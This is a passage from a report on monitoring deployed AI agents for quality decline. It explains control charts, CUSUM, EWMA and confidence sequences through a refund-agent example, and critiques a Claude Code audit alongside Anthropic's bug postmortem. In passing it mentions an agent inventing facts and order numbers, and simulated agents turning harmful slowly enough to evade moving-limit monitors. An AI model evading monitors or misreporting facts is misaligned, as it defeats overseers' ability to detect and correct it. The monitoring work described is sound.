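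The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in up to a million tokens at once. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests.

The second bug came from a faulty setting on some servers. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens seem likely, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

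The third fault was harder to find. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its servers sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. The following August, it removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which failed only with certain batch sizes and model settings. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Because batch sizes depend on demand, a fault like this could appear at some times of day and not others without anyone intending it, although Anthropic doesn't report such a pattern.

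Averages hide this sort of fault, as they did with the deletion bug in Claude Code. Suppose a routing bug like the first one raises the error rate of the retailer's affected decisions from 3.6% to 20%. If it affects 0.8% of all decisions, the overall error rate rises only to 3.7%. If it instead affects 16% of decisions for one hour, about 67 of that hour's 417 decisions go to the wrong servers, and the hour's error rate rises to 6.2%. That adds only 11 errors to the day's total, so the daily rate is again 3.7%.

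The harm was also uneven across users. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If 100 customers each sent five requests and 16% of the requests were misrouted, independent routing would leave about 58 customers with at least one misrouted request. Perfectly sticky routing would leave 16 customers with all five requests misrouted and the rest with none. The average is the same, but those 16 customers would think the agent was broken while the others noticed nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one misrouted message.

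The retailer can't see its supplier's servers, but it can check whether errors cluster in certain conversations. If the same conversation contains two or three wrong decisions far more often than chance would produce, and the cases aren't unusually hard, sticky routing is a possible cause.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. Reports differed between platforms. On Amazon's cloud service, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. It has since written more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on the servers customers use.

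Anthropic also denied that it makes its models worse at busy times: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't verify this, but the bugs it described in detail are another possible explanation for the complaints. The statement covers only deliberate reductions, and a change meant to balance the load did accidentally make answers worse.

A shortage of capacity usually looks different, and the retailer would notice it mainly in its decision volume. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) describes an incident from about 14:00 to 15:26 UTC on 21 January 2026, when the company had too few servers to meet demand. Some requests failed and others were slow until it added more. Anthropic posted its first notice 44 minutes after the problem began, whereas the routing bug lasted a month before the first fix. The "error rate" in such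 a notice counts failed requests, not wrong decisions, but a failed request can still lead to a wrong decision, for instance if an agent refuses a claim because it couldn't load the photograph.

### Reviewers over a shift

Tschisgale and Wulff point out that human judgement also varies over the day. They cite *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of about 1,100 Israeli parole board rulings. Judges ruled for about 65% of prisoners at the start of each session. The share fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a meal break. The study linked this pattern to mental fatigue.

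The order of the cases could explain much of this. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. These prisoners were less likely to win parole at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

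Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, noted that favourable rulings took longer than rejections. If judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short rejections, even if the judges aren't tired. His simulations showed that this could produce a large part of the drop in favourable rulings. The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In *Impossibly hungry judges*, Lakens (2017) argued that if hunger had such a strong effect, people would notice it everywhere in daily life.

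Later studies with more data suggest a smaller and less consistent effect. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) found that hand-washing compliance among more than 4,000 hospital staff fell by about 9 percentage points over a 12-hour shift. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) found no such decline in the judgements of nurses on a medical helpline. The effect of fatigue may depend on the task. Hand washing is a routine precaution that is easy to skip, and so is opening the receipt before approving a refund. Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, had similarly repetitive work.

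The retailer's staff may create the same problem as the parole boards if they choose their own cases. If they clear simple refunds first and leave disputed claims until the end of a shift, the approval rate will fall in the afternoon even if they stay alert. The software should therefore hand out cases of each type in random order and spread planted tests evenly over the shift. It should also record when each reviewer started work, because at 4pm a reviewer who started at noon may be less tired than one who started at 8am.

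### Comparing the same hours

Each decision record includes the UTC offset, so analysts can compare hours in either UTC or local time. Suppliers usually report incidents in UTC, while customers and reviewers follow local time. The end of British Summer Time helps to show which of the two an error pattern follows. If errors peak at 3am local time before the clocks go back and at 2am afterwards, the cause is probably a computer job scheduled in UTC. If the peak stays at 3am, the cause is more likely to be people's habits or a job scheduled in local time.

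An hour with 25 audited decisions is too small a sample to judge on its own, so it helps to combine the same hour across several weeks. Eight Tuesdays at 8pm give 200 audited decisions and a 95% margin of about 2.6 points. Combining the four hours from 6pm to 10pm on all weekdays over those eight weeks gives 4,000 decisions and a margin of about 0.6 points, but this can hide a fault that lasts only an hour.

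A statistical model can use all the data at once. Logistic regression estimates the chance, p, that a decision is wrong:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + type + version + hour + weekday

The model compares refunds with refunds and version 4.2 with version 4.2, so an hour doesn't look bad just because more claims arrive then. With separate terms for hour and weekday, it estimates 29 differences instead of the 167 needed to treat every hour of the week separately. This assumes the daily pattern has the same shape every day. If weekends look different, the retailer can give them their own hourly pattern by adding 23 terms.

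### Running the same cases every hour

No statistical model can correct for differences that the log doesn't record. For example, customers who write at 3am may describe the damage less clearly. The hourly table in a user's audit of Claude Code sessions has the same weakness, because people may do different work at different hours. Running identical test cases every hour holds the work constant.

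For example, the retailer could replay 50 old cases with known answers. Cases that the agent sometimes gets wrong are best, since a case it always gets right will rarely reveal a small change. Tschisgale and Wulff chose a question of medium difficulty for this reason. A varied set also avoids the main limitation of their study, that a pattern in one question may not hold for others.

A second set of tests can use the live order and courier systems. If results get worse at 2am in the live tests but not in the replays, the model is probably fine and the engineers should look at the courier's upload.

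Each test should start in a new session. If the supplier's routing is sticky and all 50 tests run in one session, they may all go to the same server, leaving the others untested. Over four weeks, 50 tests an hour give 1,400 results for each hour of the day. At an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is at most about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a moderate daily pattern.

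Rare faults are much harder to find this way. A routing bug that affects 0.8% of sessions will affect about 10 of the day's 1,200 tests, and if it raises their error rate by 20 percentage points, it will add only about two errors a day. Even in an hour when the bug affects 16% of sessions, it will add fewer than two errors across 50 tests. Checks for a specific symptom can be more sensitive. Anthropic, for example, now tests for unexpected characters before it releases changes to its servers.

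Cost limits how often anyone runs full tests. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own single-letter checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but work only with suppliers that reveal token probabilities. To look for a daily rhythm, the retailer would also have to regroup the results by hour, comparing 24 days of answers from 3pm with 24 days from 3am.

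## Detecting a change in a rate over time

Suppose the retailer's auditors now check 500 refunds a day, and find 10 errors on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. The agents may have become worse, but agents with a steady error rate of 2% would also make 15 or more errors on about one day in 12. The retailer needs a rule that detects a real rise quickly without raising too many false alarms.

### Kinds of drift

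| What changes | Refund example |
|---|---|
| The inputs | The retailer starts selling furniture, so refund requests now involve collection charges |
| The relation between an input and the correct decision | The retailer extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, so a request on day 45 is now valid |
| The agent's behaviour | The supplier updates the model, and the agent stops deducting discounts |

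*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, a 2023 survey, calls a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers "real drift". Changes in the agent's own behaviour matter more with language models than they did in older work on drift. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) notes that the model, its tools, its retrieved data and its rules for refusing requests can all change during deployment.

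Changed inputs may do no harm, since the agents may handle furniture as well as kettles. But a policy change can do a lot of harm without visibly changing the agents' work. Agents that still apply the old 30-day rule will keep refusing day-45 requests, and only an auditor who uses the new policy will mark those refusals as wrong.

A change in an agent's behaviour shows up when it handles the same case differently. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases in a fixed test set where two consecutive versions of the agent choose different outcomes, such as paying or refusing. This measure would miss a new version paying £180 where the old one paid £150, because both outcomes are payments, so *RADE* also recommends scoring correctness.

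Drift also varies in speed. The new return period causes a sudden change because it takes effect on a single day. If customers move from email to a new app over two months, the change is gradual, and old and new kinds of request arrive side by side. Gift returns every January cause a recurring change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also describes incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages, each perhaps too small to detect. For instance, fraudsters might improve their faked photographs a little every week.

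### A control chart for refunds

Walter Shewhart developed control charts in the 1920s to monitor factory production. The chart shows each day's error rate between two limits, and a point outside them raises an alarm. For a baseline rate p and a daily sample of n, the usual limits are three standard errors from the baseline:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a baseline of 2% and 500 refunds a day, the limits are about 0.1% and 3.9%, so an alarm requires either at least 20 errors in a day or none. A day with no recorded errors is more likely to result from a fault in the audit than from the agents making no errors.

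If the error rate stays at 2%, the chart raises a false alarm about once in 320 days. If the rate jumps to 5%, the chart usually raises an alarm on the first day. But if it rises to 3%, the average day has 15 errors, and only about one day in eight has the 20 or more that trigger an alarm. There is a 16% chance that the chart will raise no alarm for two weeks, and in that time the fleet will make about 1,100 more wrong refunds than usual.

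### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM

A control chart considers each day separately, so it ignores the combined evidence of 16, 17 and 15 errors on three successive days. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Each result changes the total according to how much more likely that result is at an error rate of 3% than at 2%:

Wrong refund: ln(0.03 / 0.02) = +0.405

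Correct refund: ln(0.97 / 0.98) = −0.0103

The total never falls below zero. At an error rate of 2%, an average day has 10 wrong refunds and 490 correct ones, which would lower the total by about 1.0, so it stays near zero. At 3%, an average day has 15 wrong and 485 correct, which raises the total by about 1.1. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The last time the total was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began.

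*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses an equivalent form, in which each error adds 1 and every decision, right or wrong, subtracts a reference value. This value is 0.0247 for rates of 2% and 3%, so the total tends to climb only if more than 2.47% of refunds are wrong. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that a reference value about halfway between the old and new rates detects that particular rise fastest for a given frequency of false alarms. The retailer would need a lower reference value to detect a smaller rise efficiently.

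### Choosing the alarm threshold

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays real ones. For the retailer's chart, standard approximations give these averages:

Days between false alarms = (e^H − H − 1) / 0.97

Days to detect a rise to 3% = (H − 1 + e^−H) / 1.11

H is the threshold plus 0.13, because the total usually overshoots the threshold slightly. With a threshold of 5, H is 5.13, and the retailer can expect a false alarm about every 170 days. If the total is at zero when the rate rises, the retailer can expect to detect the rise after about 3.7 days.

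| Threshold | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 170 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 470 | 4.6 |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms almost three times rarer but adds 0.9 days to the detection delay. A rise from 2% to 3% causes 80 more wrong refunds a day, so using a threshold of 6 instead of 5 means about 72 more wrong refunds each time such a rise happens. It also spares the retailer about 1.4 false alarms a year. If investigating a false alarm takes an engineer an hour, a threshold of 5 is probably better.

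A threshold of 5.6 gives about the same frequency of false alarms as the control chart, which allows a fair comparison.

| True error rate | Control chart: average days to an alarm | CUSUM: average days to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (false alarm) | 320 | 310 |
| 2.5% | 35 | 14 |
| 3% | 8 | 4 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |

The CUSUM detects small, lasting rises much faster, but it has no advantage for large rises or for rises that last only an afternoon.

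Running more charts also produces more false alarms. If the retailer runs 10 charts, one for each of its five decision types in each of two agent versions, and each chart gives a false alarm every 310 days, the retailer will get one about every month.

### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a compromise between the two charts. Each day's average combines the new error rate with the previous average:

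New average = 0.2 × today's rate + 0.8 × previous average

In the weighted average, today's result has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%, so results matter less as they age. Averaging removes much of the daily noise, which narrows the three-sigma limits to about 1.4% and 2.6%. If the error rate rises to 3%, the average will typically cross the upper limit on the fifth day.

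An EWMA is easier to explain than a CUSUM because its value is still an error rate. Giving today's result a smaller weight makes the EWMA better at detecting small rises but slower to detect large ones. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* reports that Neuburger and colleagues compared four kinds of control chart on hospital data and found CUSUM effective at quickly detecting rises in adverse events.

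### When the mix of cases changes

All these charts can raise an alarm when the cases become harder, even if the agents handle each kind of case as well as before. Similarly, a hospital that starts to accept sicker surgical patients will have more deaths. To account for this, Steiner and colleagues proposed a risk-adjusted CUSUM in 2000, in which the score for each operation depends on the patient's risk beforehand, so an unexpected death adds more to the total than a likely one.

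For the retailer, let p be the expected chance of an error on a given case. To detect a 50% rise in the odds of an error, the scores are:

Wrong decision: ln(1.5 / (1 + 0.5p))

Correct decision: −ln(1 + 0.5p)

The agents get 6% of claims for visible damage wrong and 22% of claims for hidden faults. An error adds 0.376 for visible damage and 0.301 for a hidden fault, while a correct decision subtracts 0.030 for visible damage and 0.104 for a hidden fault.

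If hidden faults grow from a quarter of claims to half, the overall error rate on claims rises from 10% to 14%. With 300 audited claims a day, an ordinary CUSUM with a baseline of 10% will climb by about 2.4 a day and pass a threshold of 5 in about two days. The risk-adjusted scores would instead lower the total by about 3.1 on an average day, keeping it near zero.

The expected risks can come from a logistic regression like the one for comparing hours, fitted to a baseline period. The regression should use only facts known before the decision. It should also leave out the agent version, because otherwise a bad version would raise the expected risks and its extra errors would not trigger an alarm. The adjustment is only as good as the regression. If customers start sending blurrier photographs and the regression does not include image quality, the extra errors will wrongly count against the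 agents.

Hospitals also use a simpler chart, the variable life-adjusted display, which shows the running difference between expected and actual deaths. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, used simulations to show that the risk-adjusted CUSUM detects changes better. They recommend running the CUSUM in the background if staff prefer the simpler display. Steiner helped invent the risk-adjusted CUSUM, but the retailer could easily check the result by repeating such a simulation with its own error rates.

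### When there is too much data

Ordinary control limits get narrower as the sample grows, because they allow only for sampling error. With very large samples, harmless daily differences can put many points outside the limits.

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives an extreme example using 20 weeks of data on whether hospital patients were seen within four hours. There were about 280,000 attendances a week, and 4.7% of patients waited longer than four hours. The three-sigma limits are about 4.6% and 4.8%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them, which makes the chart useless as an alarm.

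In 2002, David Laney, a statistician and quality engineer, published a remedy called the p′ chart. It measures each period's distance from the average in ordinary standard errors. The typical change in this distance between consecutive periods is then used to estimate how much the distances vary, and the width of the limits is multiplied by that estimate. For the hospital data, this factor is about 11, which gives limits of roughly 3.4% and 6.0%, and all 20 weeks fall inside. If sampling error explains all the variation, the factor is about 1 and the chart is almost the same as an ordinary one.

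The retailer's audits of 500 refunds are too small for this to matter much. But suppose software could reliably check all 8,000 refunds each day, and the true error rate naturally varied around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Ordinary limits of 1.5% and 2.5% would raise an alarm on about one day in six. Laney's limits would be about 1.0% and 3.0%.

Wider limits can also hide a problem worth fixing. If the error rate jumps every Monday because the courier's system is down on Sundays, the p′ chart includes those jumps in its estimate of normal variation. The retailer should look for such patterns before accepting the wider limits.

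### Checking continuously

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If the retailer tests each day's refunds at the 5% level, it can expect about 18 false alarms a year even if its agents haven't changed. Testing each day all the refunds made since launch doesn't solve this, because every extra look adds to the chance of a false alarm.

In simulations from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), an ordinary lower confidence bound kept to its intended false-alarm rate of 10% when checked once, but quickly exceeded it when checked continuously. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks brings the false-alarm rate back within its limit, but makes the test much less sensitive because it ignores how much successive results overlap.

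A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one calculated after each result, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. So the retailer can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a bet. The retailer stakes £1 against the claim that at most 2% of refunds are wrong. Each wrong refund multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 2%, the stake doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach £20, the retailer can reject the claim, no matter how many times it has checked the data. To get the confidence sequence, the retailer makes a similar bet against every possible error rate and keeps the rates it hasn't yet rejected.

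The logarithms of the two multipliers are +0.405 and −0.0103, the same as the CUSUM scores, but the CUSUM's total can't fall below zero. Because of this floor, a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, but it will also detect a later change sooner. Without the floor, 100 days at an error rate of 2% would lower the total to about −97. If the rate then rose to 3%, the total would take about 90 days to reach 3.0, the logarithm of 20.

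A monitor can get around this by starting a new test every day and raising an alarm when any of them rejects the baseline. This method no longer guarantees that a false alarm will probably never happen, but it can still limit how often false alarms happen. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Lorden that if each test has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 100 days.

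### Ignoring harmless changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should respond to worse results, not to every change in the data. Their method adds a tolerance to an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate before deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound of a confidence sequence for the live error rate exceeds that sum. If the retailer's pre-release tests give an upper bound of 2.3% and the retailer can tolerate one more percentage point, the alarm goes off when the live error rate is almost certainly above 3.3%.

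In one experiment, a model learned to read clean images of handwritten digits and was then tested on images distorted in several ways. Only shifting the digits to a different position consistently raised its error rate beyond the tolerance, although to a person this looked like the least harmful distortion. In another experiment, which used photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog consistently raised the error rate that far. A monitor that looked for any change in the images could have raised an alarm in every case.

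The method needs correct answers for at least some live decisions, although those answers can arrive late. When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. A long period with few errors can therefore hide a recent increase, so the retailer would still need to start new tests regularly.

### Uses with language-model agents

These methods are beginning to appear in work on agents, mostly in research. *AgentAssay* (2026) mentions agentrial, a testing tool that includes CUSUM drift detection but has no published paper. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with automated risk decisions, recommends confidence sequences in theory but uses simpler thresholds in its own evaluation.

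*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential testing to a single run of an agent. Another model scores the run after every step, and the software estimates how much more likely those scores are in a failed run than in a successful one. It stops the run when this ratio passes a threshold. On one dataset, this kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The threshold comes from past successful runs, and the retailer would need at least 59 of them to be 95% confident of wrongly stopping at most 5% of successful runs. It should collect new ones after a release because the scores may change. The method could stop a run that is mishandling a damage claim, but it doesn't measure whether the fleet's error rate has risen.

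Some decisions can't be marked right or wrong even afterwards. If a coding agent redesigns the retailer's refund page to reduce complaints, the only evidence is a noisy comparison of complaints before and after. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) uses such evidence to calculate upper and lower bounds on how many of an agent's decisions were correct. The bounds remain valid if someone stops the agent early because its results look bad. The paper tries the method on Claude Opus and Claude Haiku as they work to make an open-source Python package run faster.

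Alarm rules developed on one model may not work well on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules for detecting drift within long conversations on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations, respectively. A third detector never raised an alarm, because its code left out part of a formula. The retailer could find such a bug by testing its charts on a month of invented results with a known rise in errors.

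### Setting and resetting the baseline

The retailer can take its baseline from a period of normal work, to see whether the agents have changed, or from a fixed standard, such as "no more than 2% of refunds may be wrong", to see whether they are good enough.

Estimating a baseline from past work takes a lot of data. One day with 10 errors in 500 refunds is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6%. Twenty days with 200 errors in 10,000 refunds narrow the range to between 1.7% and 2.3%. Even with twenty days of data, the true rate could be 2.3% while the retailer uses 2%. The CUSUM with a threshold of 5.6 would then raise a false alarm about every 35 days instead of every 310. A longer baseline period or a higher threshold would help. The period should also exclude known incidents, since a week with a broken payment tool would raise the baseline and hide later problems.

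A new release may need a new baseline. Suppose version 5 gets only 1.5% of refunds wrong. If the chart keeps its old baseline of 2%, the error rate could rise back to 2% without setting off an alarm. The retailer should keep the old baseline until version 5 has passed its comparison with version 4.2 and auditors have checked enough of its decisions. Deciding which smaller changes, such as a modified tool or a shift in workload, should trigger new checks is harder. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how developers validate agents, describes turning such signals into clear triggers as an unsolved problem.

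The retailer shouldn't reset the baseline just to stop an alarm. If version 5 gets 2.6% of refunds wrong and its own first weeks become the baseline, 2.6% will count as normal on the chart. A second chart with a fixed standard of 2% would still show the problem.

A moving baseline, such as the average of the previous 30 days, is suitable for detecting sudden changes. Chauvin and colleagues used one to look for such changes in suppliers' models, and reported a change only when their measure jumped at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. But a moving baseline can hide slow deterioration. If the retailer's error rate rises by 0.02 points a day, it doubles from 2% to 4% in 100 days. The 30-day average rises too, and is never more than about 0.3 points behind. That gap is far too small to detect on a daily control chart with limits 1.9 points from the baseline. A CUSUM with a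 fixed baseline of 2% would typically raise an alarm by about day 40, when the rate is 2.8%.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same trade-off in simulated groups of agents that learn from one another. Fixed limits raised alarms about ordinary learning, while moving limits adjusted to an agent that turned harmful slowly enough, so they missed the change. The researchers suspect that no monitor can avoid both problems, but they haven't proved it.

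To account for recurring changes, the retailer could compare this January's error rate with last January's, when customers were also returning gifts, but the agents, products and returns policy may all have changed since then. Running the previous agent version on a small random share of this January's refunds would give a fairer baseline.

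## Early signs of degradation and the search for a cause

Control charts depend on auditors' verdicts, which can take days or weeks, but the log shows within seconds what the agents did. If the agents suddenly stop opening receipts, the retailer can investigate that afternoon, before auditors have marked any refunds wrong.

### Signals that come before a verdict

Ordinary logs contain several signs of trouble, but each can also change for harmless reasons.

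| Signal | A rise that comes with worse decisions | A rise that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (tool calls) per task | The agent repeats a search that keeps failing | A new rule makes it open the receipt before every refund |
| Retries | The agent resends a payment to the same wrong account | The payment system is slow for an hour, and second attempts succeed |
| Tool errors | The agent makes up order numbers | Customers mistype their order numbers |
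| Requests for help | The agent no longer recognises routine cases | The retailer tells it to ask about all furniture returns |
| Interruptions | Staff see more mistakes in progress | More staff are watching |
| Reversals (decisions that someone later undoes) | The agent refuses valid claims, and staff overturn the refusals | More customers send a better photograph after a refusal |

A fall in a metric can matter as much as a rise. If tool calls per refund drop from 2.0 to 1.5, the agents may have stopped checking the receipt, or engineers may have put the order details in the prompt, which saves a lookup. Fewer requests for help may mean that the agents have improved or that they now guess instead of asking.

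Auditors can test whether a signal predicts mistakes by comparing decisions with and without it. If they find 3 errors in 300 refunds where the agent opened the receipt and 15 in 300 where it didn't, a skipped receipt is a useful warning, at least for this version of the agent and this kind of work. The refunds where it skipped the receipt may have been harder, so replaying them and forcing the agent to open the receipt would better test whether skipping it caused the errors.

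### An audit of Claude Code logs

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code tried to measure its decline from signals like these. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four systems-programming projects. The logs ran from 30 January to 1 April.

| | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar | 24 Mar to 1 Apr |
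|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.0 (weekly figures) |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

An agent that reads a file, its tests and the code that depends on it before making a change is less likely to break something, so a fall from 6.6 reads per edit to 2.0 is a plausible warning sign. The audit's ratio of research to changes, which also counts searches, fell almost as steeply, from 8.7 to 2.8, so the agent had not simply replaced reading with searching.

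Another of the audit's measures is weaker. The user wrote a script that stopped the agent from ending its work with phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?". The script was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But the user added each phrase after an incident, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script did not exist yet.

Some users believed that Claude Code worked better outside US business hours. The audit tested this with an hourly table of the estimated length of the model's reasoning, which does not measure the quality of its work. Claude Code stores a signature with each block of reasoning, and in 7,146 blocks with visible text, the signature correlated closely with the text's length (0.97). From 8 March, the median estimate was 589 characters between 9am and 5pm Pacific time and 485 characters from 6pm to 5am, the opposite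 of what the users expected.

The audit nevertheless concluded that reasoning now depended on server load, because the longest hourly median was 8.8 times the shortest, up from 2.6 times before. The longest median, at 1am, came from only 13 blocks. Without 1am and 6am (50 blocks), the ratio is again 2.6. The audit's text also gives 5pm as the lowest hour, but its table shows lower values for 7pm and 9pm.

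### Who wrote the audit

The analysis exists in two versions. The first is a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page, which VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates to 2 April 2026. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traces the account that filed it to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The second is the copy that benvanik posted, with an introduction saying that Claude produced the report from "my extensive data".

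The copy ends with a note, written in the name of Claude Opus 4.6, that credits "Ben" with building the analysis tools. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* quoted the same note, so both versions contain it. Laurenzo therefore filed the complaint, benvanik apparently supplied the logs and tools, and Claude wrote the analysis. Press reports such as LeadDev's attribute the findings to Laurenzo and don't mention benvanik or Claude.

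Laurenzo also wrote that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. But colleagues who discuss a tool every day are not independent witnesses, and they may have been doing similar work.

### Other explanations for the numbers

The user's work changed during the same weeks. In February, the user ran one to three agent sessions at a time, but by early March was running five to ten or more, across ten projects. New projects need new files, which the agent cannot read before writing them. This could explain part of the rise in whole-file writes, from 4.9% to 10.0% of changes.

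Subagents may also have distorted the counts. They made 26% of the requests in March, partly to do research for other agents. If a subagent reads a file and reports back, the main agent can edit that file without opening it.

Running more agents should, if anything, lower the number of interruptions per tool call, because one person can't watch ten sessions closely. But after 8 March the user gave up running sessions in parallel and went back to supervising one at a time. Closer supervision could explain some of the rise from 5.9 interruptions to 11.4, even if the agent made no more mistakes.

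The baseline is also based on little data, because the user had lost most of the January logs and the "good" period covers only two weeks. The audit's percentages imply that this period contains about 1,200 edits and 15 interruptions, compared with more than 14,000 edits in each of the next two periods. Reads per edit were unstable even before the changes that people later blamed, falling from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the following week.

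Claude wrote the report, which is a further problem because a model can write a persuasive account based on faulty data. According to the report, requests to Anthropic's servers rose 80-fold between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341. But the report also lists 5,608 user prompts in February, and each prompt needs at least one request. Most of February's requests must therefore be missing, so neither the 80-fold increase nor the cost estimates based on it can be right.

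Even with these problems, the shift in behaviour is too large and consistent to be chance. The agent was working differently on these projects in March. The audit can't establish how much worse the work was, because nobody marked a sample of it as right or wrong. To measure this, the user could have restored the code from 50 old tasks, rerun the tasks under different reasoning settings and had engineers judge the results without knowing which setting produced each one.

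### Anthropic's reply and later findings

The audit's main claim was that quality fell as Anthropic began to hide the model's reasoning, a change that reached all of the user's sessions between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that the change affected only the display. He said local logs no longer contained the reasoning text, so a model analysing them might wrongly conclude that no reasoning had taken place.

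Cherny's reply addresses the hidden reasoning but not the counts of reads and edits, which don't depend on the reasoning text. The estimated length of the reasoning had also fallen by about two-thirds in late February, when users could still see it. Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain that drop. From 9 February, Opus 4.6 used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. On 3 March, Claude Code lowered its default effort to medium, which Anthropic later dated to 4 March.

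In a later comment, bcherny reported on five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all used high effort. On the turns where Claude invented facts, such as a software version, it had produced no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but another still got poor results. Because the user submitted the five transcripts for their errors, they can't be used to estimate how often turns without reasoning succeed.

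In its April postmortem, Anthropic confirmed three faults but did not mention the audit or adaptive thinking. None of the three can explain the first drop in reads per edit, to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, because the earliest began on 4 March. Adaptive thinking and the growing workload both fit the date better. Two of the faults, the lower effort setting and the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, may have contributed to the later decline. The third, an instruction to write briefly, came two weeks after the logs end.

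Other outside measurements add little evidence of a decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but gives no sample size or method. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, about the same as the 51% and 50% for two older Claude models.

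The audit included a request for Anthropic to report how much the model reasons, even when Anthropic hides the reasoning text. Anthropic's API documentation page *Extended thinking* describes a field that gives the number of reasoning tokens in each response, so a company that uses the API can track reasoning per decision without estimating it from signatures.

### Automatic monitors on live agents

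Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that watches several signals at once, including the text, the tool, the response time and, where available, the model's confidence in its tokens. The monitor learns from successful runs what an agent's next step usually looks like, then uses a CUSUM to track differences between expected and actual steps. It takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step and needs no judge model.

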